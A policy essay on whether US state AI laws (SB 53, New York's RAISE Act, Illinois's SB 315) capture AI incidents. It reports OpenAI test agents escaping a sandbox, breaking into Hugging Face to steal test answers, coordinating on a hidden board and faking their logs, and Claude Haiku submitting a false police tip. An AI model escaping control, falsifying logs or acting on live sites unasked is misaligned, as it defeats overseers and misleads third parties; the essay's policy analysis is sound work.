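SB 53's biggest test came in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attackers were its own agents. It had been testing how well they could hack, inside an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown security flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

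Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through whether SB 53 required a report. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. That left only deception. To count, a model must:

1. use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
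2. do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour;
3. demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk by doing it.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met each of the three conditions but doubted that they had met all of them. In August a state emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold".

Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, 700 of them had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs are fairly good evidence of deception, so the first condition looks easier to meet now than it did when the official spoke. The third condition is still doubtful. But the state could learn about the logs only because OpenAI had chosen to let investigators in. Arnold and Llerena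 had already pointed out in July that a company has to report an incident only if it meets conditions that often can't be established without an investigation, which the report was supposed to start.

Even a report might not have contained much, since SB 53 requires little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. With those answers, an outsider could tell whether the escape showed an alarming new ability or a poorly secured test environment.

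Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt or deceived.

Most of what the public learned in 2026 about AI systems escaping control therefore came from victims, volunteers and reporters, and it still changed policy. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In November an expert group convened by Newsom helped the state recommend state-set safety standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's life, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety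 framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). SB 1047 had included audits and a shutdown requirement. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and make companies disclose incidents like the OpenAI hack, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

### What New York and Illinois add

Two other states have copied SB 53 and added to it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

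| Law | Main mechanism | Evidence gap it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California) | Published frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | Outsiders don't know what precautions companies take | Whether companies follow their frameworks |
| **RAISE Act** (New York) | Incident reports within 72 hours | The state learns of incidents too late to respond | Incidents outside the narrow definition |
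| **SB 315** (Illinois) | Annual independent audits | Nobody independent checks what companies say | Whether a framework that a company follows is any good |

Arnold and Llerena point out that all three laws define a reportable incident identically. New York's shorter deadline therefore brings in reports 12 days sooner but doesn't make any more incidents reportable. The Illinois audits are a bigger improvement, because an auditor can look for things the company would prefer not to disclose. However, their quality will depend on the auditors, whom the companies may be paying. California has recently passed two laws on this problem. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems independently, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

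### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A much smaller incident shows what the definition leaves out. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and leaving the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

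The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). On 9 October, Anthropic published an account of several such incidents, which it said had "minimal real-world impact".

None of the three laws would have required a report. Nobody was hurt, which excludes the harm categories. Claude deceived someone, but the deception category covers only deception of the developer, and a spam tip hardly demonstrates catastrophic risk. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so it may also fall below the computing threshold for a "frontier" model. A tighter deadline would not have helped either, because SB 53's deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident. A company that checks its logs once a quarter could report an incident three months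 after it happened and still comply.

The spam tip could have wasted days of a murder inquiry if an officer had followed it up, although a single tip like this shouldn't be treated as a state emergency. Anthropic found enough similar behaviour to sort it into four categories, including working around restrictions on data. A regulator would learn more about how often models overstep from a list of such near misses than from waiting a decade for 50 deaths.

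Arnold and Llerena suggest a way to collect reports without creating too much paperwork. Companies would report the most serious events quickly and the rest periodically, and could anonymise and combine the reports so that they aren't punished for looking for problems. American aviation has had a roughly similar system since 1976, in which pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which can't fine them. For a case like Philadelphia, the law would also need to require that the affected organisation be told promptly, which would have let the police delete the tip in July.

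### Sandboxes, pilots and expiry dates

Governments can also produce evidence by trying out a rule before they commit to it. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. The economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that firms that entered it went on to raise about 15% more capital than comparable firms that stayed out, and were more likely to survive.

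That is a good result for the firms, but it is little evidence of whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards. The regulator also chose which firms got in, so some of them might have done well anyway. A sandbox produces evidence for policy only if someone records the relevant data. Utah's Supreme Court did this better when it opened a sandbox for new kinds of legal services in 2020, because participants had to report regularly on the services they sold and the complaints they received.

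The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. The supervising authority writes a report on each project, but can publish it only if the company agrees. Companies will presumably agree more readily when the project went well, so the published reports may make AI products look safer than they are. The authorities must also publish yearly summaries of what they have learned, which should help if they include the failures.

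States could also test rules in randomised pilots, as Ramaswamy and Perault of a16z have suggested, but this works much better for some rules than for others. A state could require audits of hiring software at 500 randomly chosen employers and compare them with 500 others. It couldn't do this with frontier labs, because there are too few. If five labs with audits had three incidents in total and five without had six, chance could easily explain the difference.

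A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, which is supposed to force them to look at the evidence. Colorado began reviewing its state agencies this way in 1976 and most other states followed within a few years, but several later gave up, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few agencies being abolished. An expiry date doesn't produce any evidence by itself, so a sunset clause works better if the law also says what to measure and who will measure it. For rare disasters, that means measuring near misses.

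A time limit can even reduce the evidence. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If the draft covered Illinois's audits and Congress passed it in 2027, the override would begin before the first audit and last until 2030. Congress would then have to decide what to do next without the audit results.

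A scheduled review is gentler, because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. In SB 53's review, the state's technology department recommends updates to terms such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", which determine the models and companies the law covers. The problem in the first year was what counts as an incident, and that question got onto the agenda only because of a hack.

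### Cost, and where process rules lead

Companies object that this documentation is expensive. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading labs have already promised to do the most burdensome parts, such as risk assessments. This reply is convincing for large companies. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost such a company at most 0.6% of its revenue. The reply is less convincing for small companies, and California's November recommendations include baseline standards for every AI company. Before extending the rules that far, a state should find out what they cost the companies already covered.

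Some opponents worry more that a government that collects information about a danger may then decide to ban something. Casper and colleagues don't deny this, but they answer that it would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The worry has some basis, since California moved from disclosure rules to proposals for shutdown powers in 14 months. But much of what persuaded the state was information that SB 53 hadn't required.

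### Reports that nobody uses

Disclosure also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% afterwards, and their study became a standard argument for disclosure. In 2019 Daniel Ho, who later co-wrote the *Science* paper, and two colleagues re-examined the data. They concluded that a salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised admissions before the grades were introduced, and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

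AI incident reports are harder to use than restaurant grades because most readers can't interpret them and companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, so the agency that receives them is important. The *Science* paper presented the American cyber-incident law of 2022 as a model, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, four years later, the law still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. The institute also looked at a proposed federal framework that would require a government test before each release. The testers couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, so the test would be nearly optional if the agency were understaffed.

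### When the company controls the evidence

Companies can also shape what they disclose. OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigation revealed much more about the agents than about the company. If an audit is to count as verification, the law should let the auditor choose which questions to ask and which dates to cover.

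Companies can also manipulate test results, even when a regulator runs the test. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) proved that a regulator who sees only a product's outputs can keep out every company that breaks a rule, without keeping out any that obey it, only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. This roughly means that any random mixture of failing results must also fail.

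Many sensible rules don't satisfy this. Suppose a regulator requires hiring software to be at least 80% accurate for both men and women. One model scores 95% for men and 75% for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that owns both could assign each applicant to one of them at random. It would then score 85% for each group and pass, even though it had improved neither model and an applicant's chances would depend on the random assignment. The regulator can't tighten the rule to exclude this company without also excluding an honest one whose single model scores 85% for both groups, because their results look the same. The regulator could tell them apart by also requiring companies to document how their products work, which more testing wouldn't reveal.
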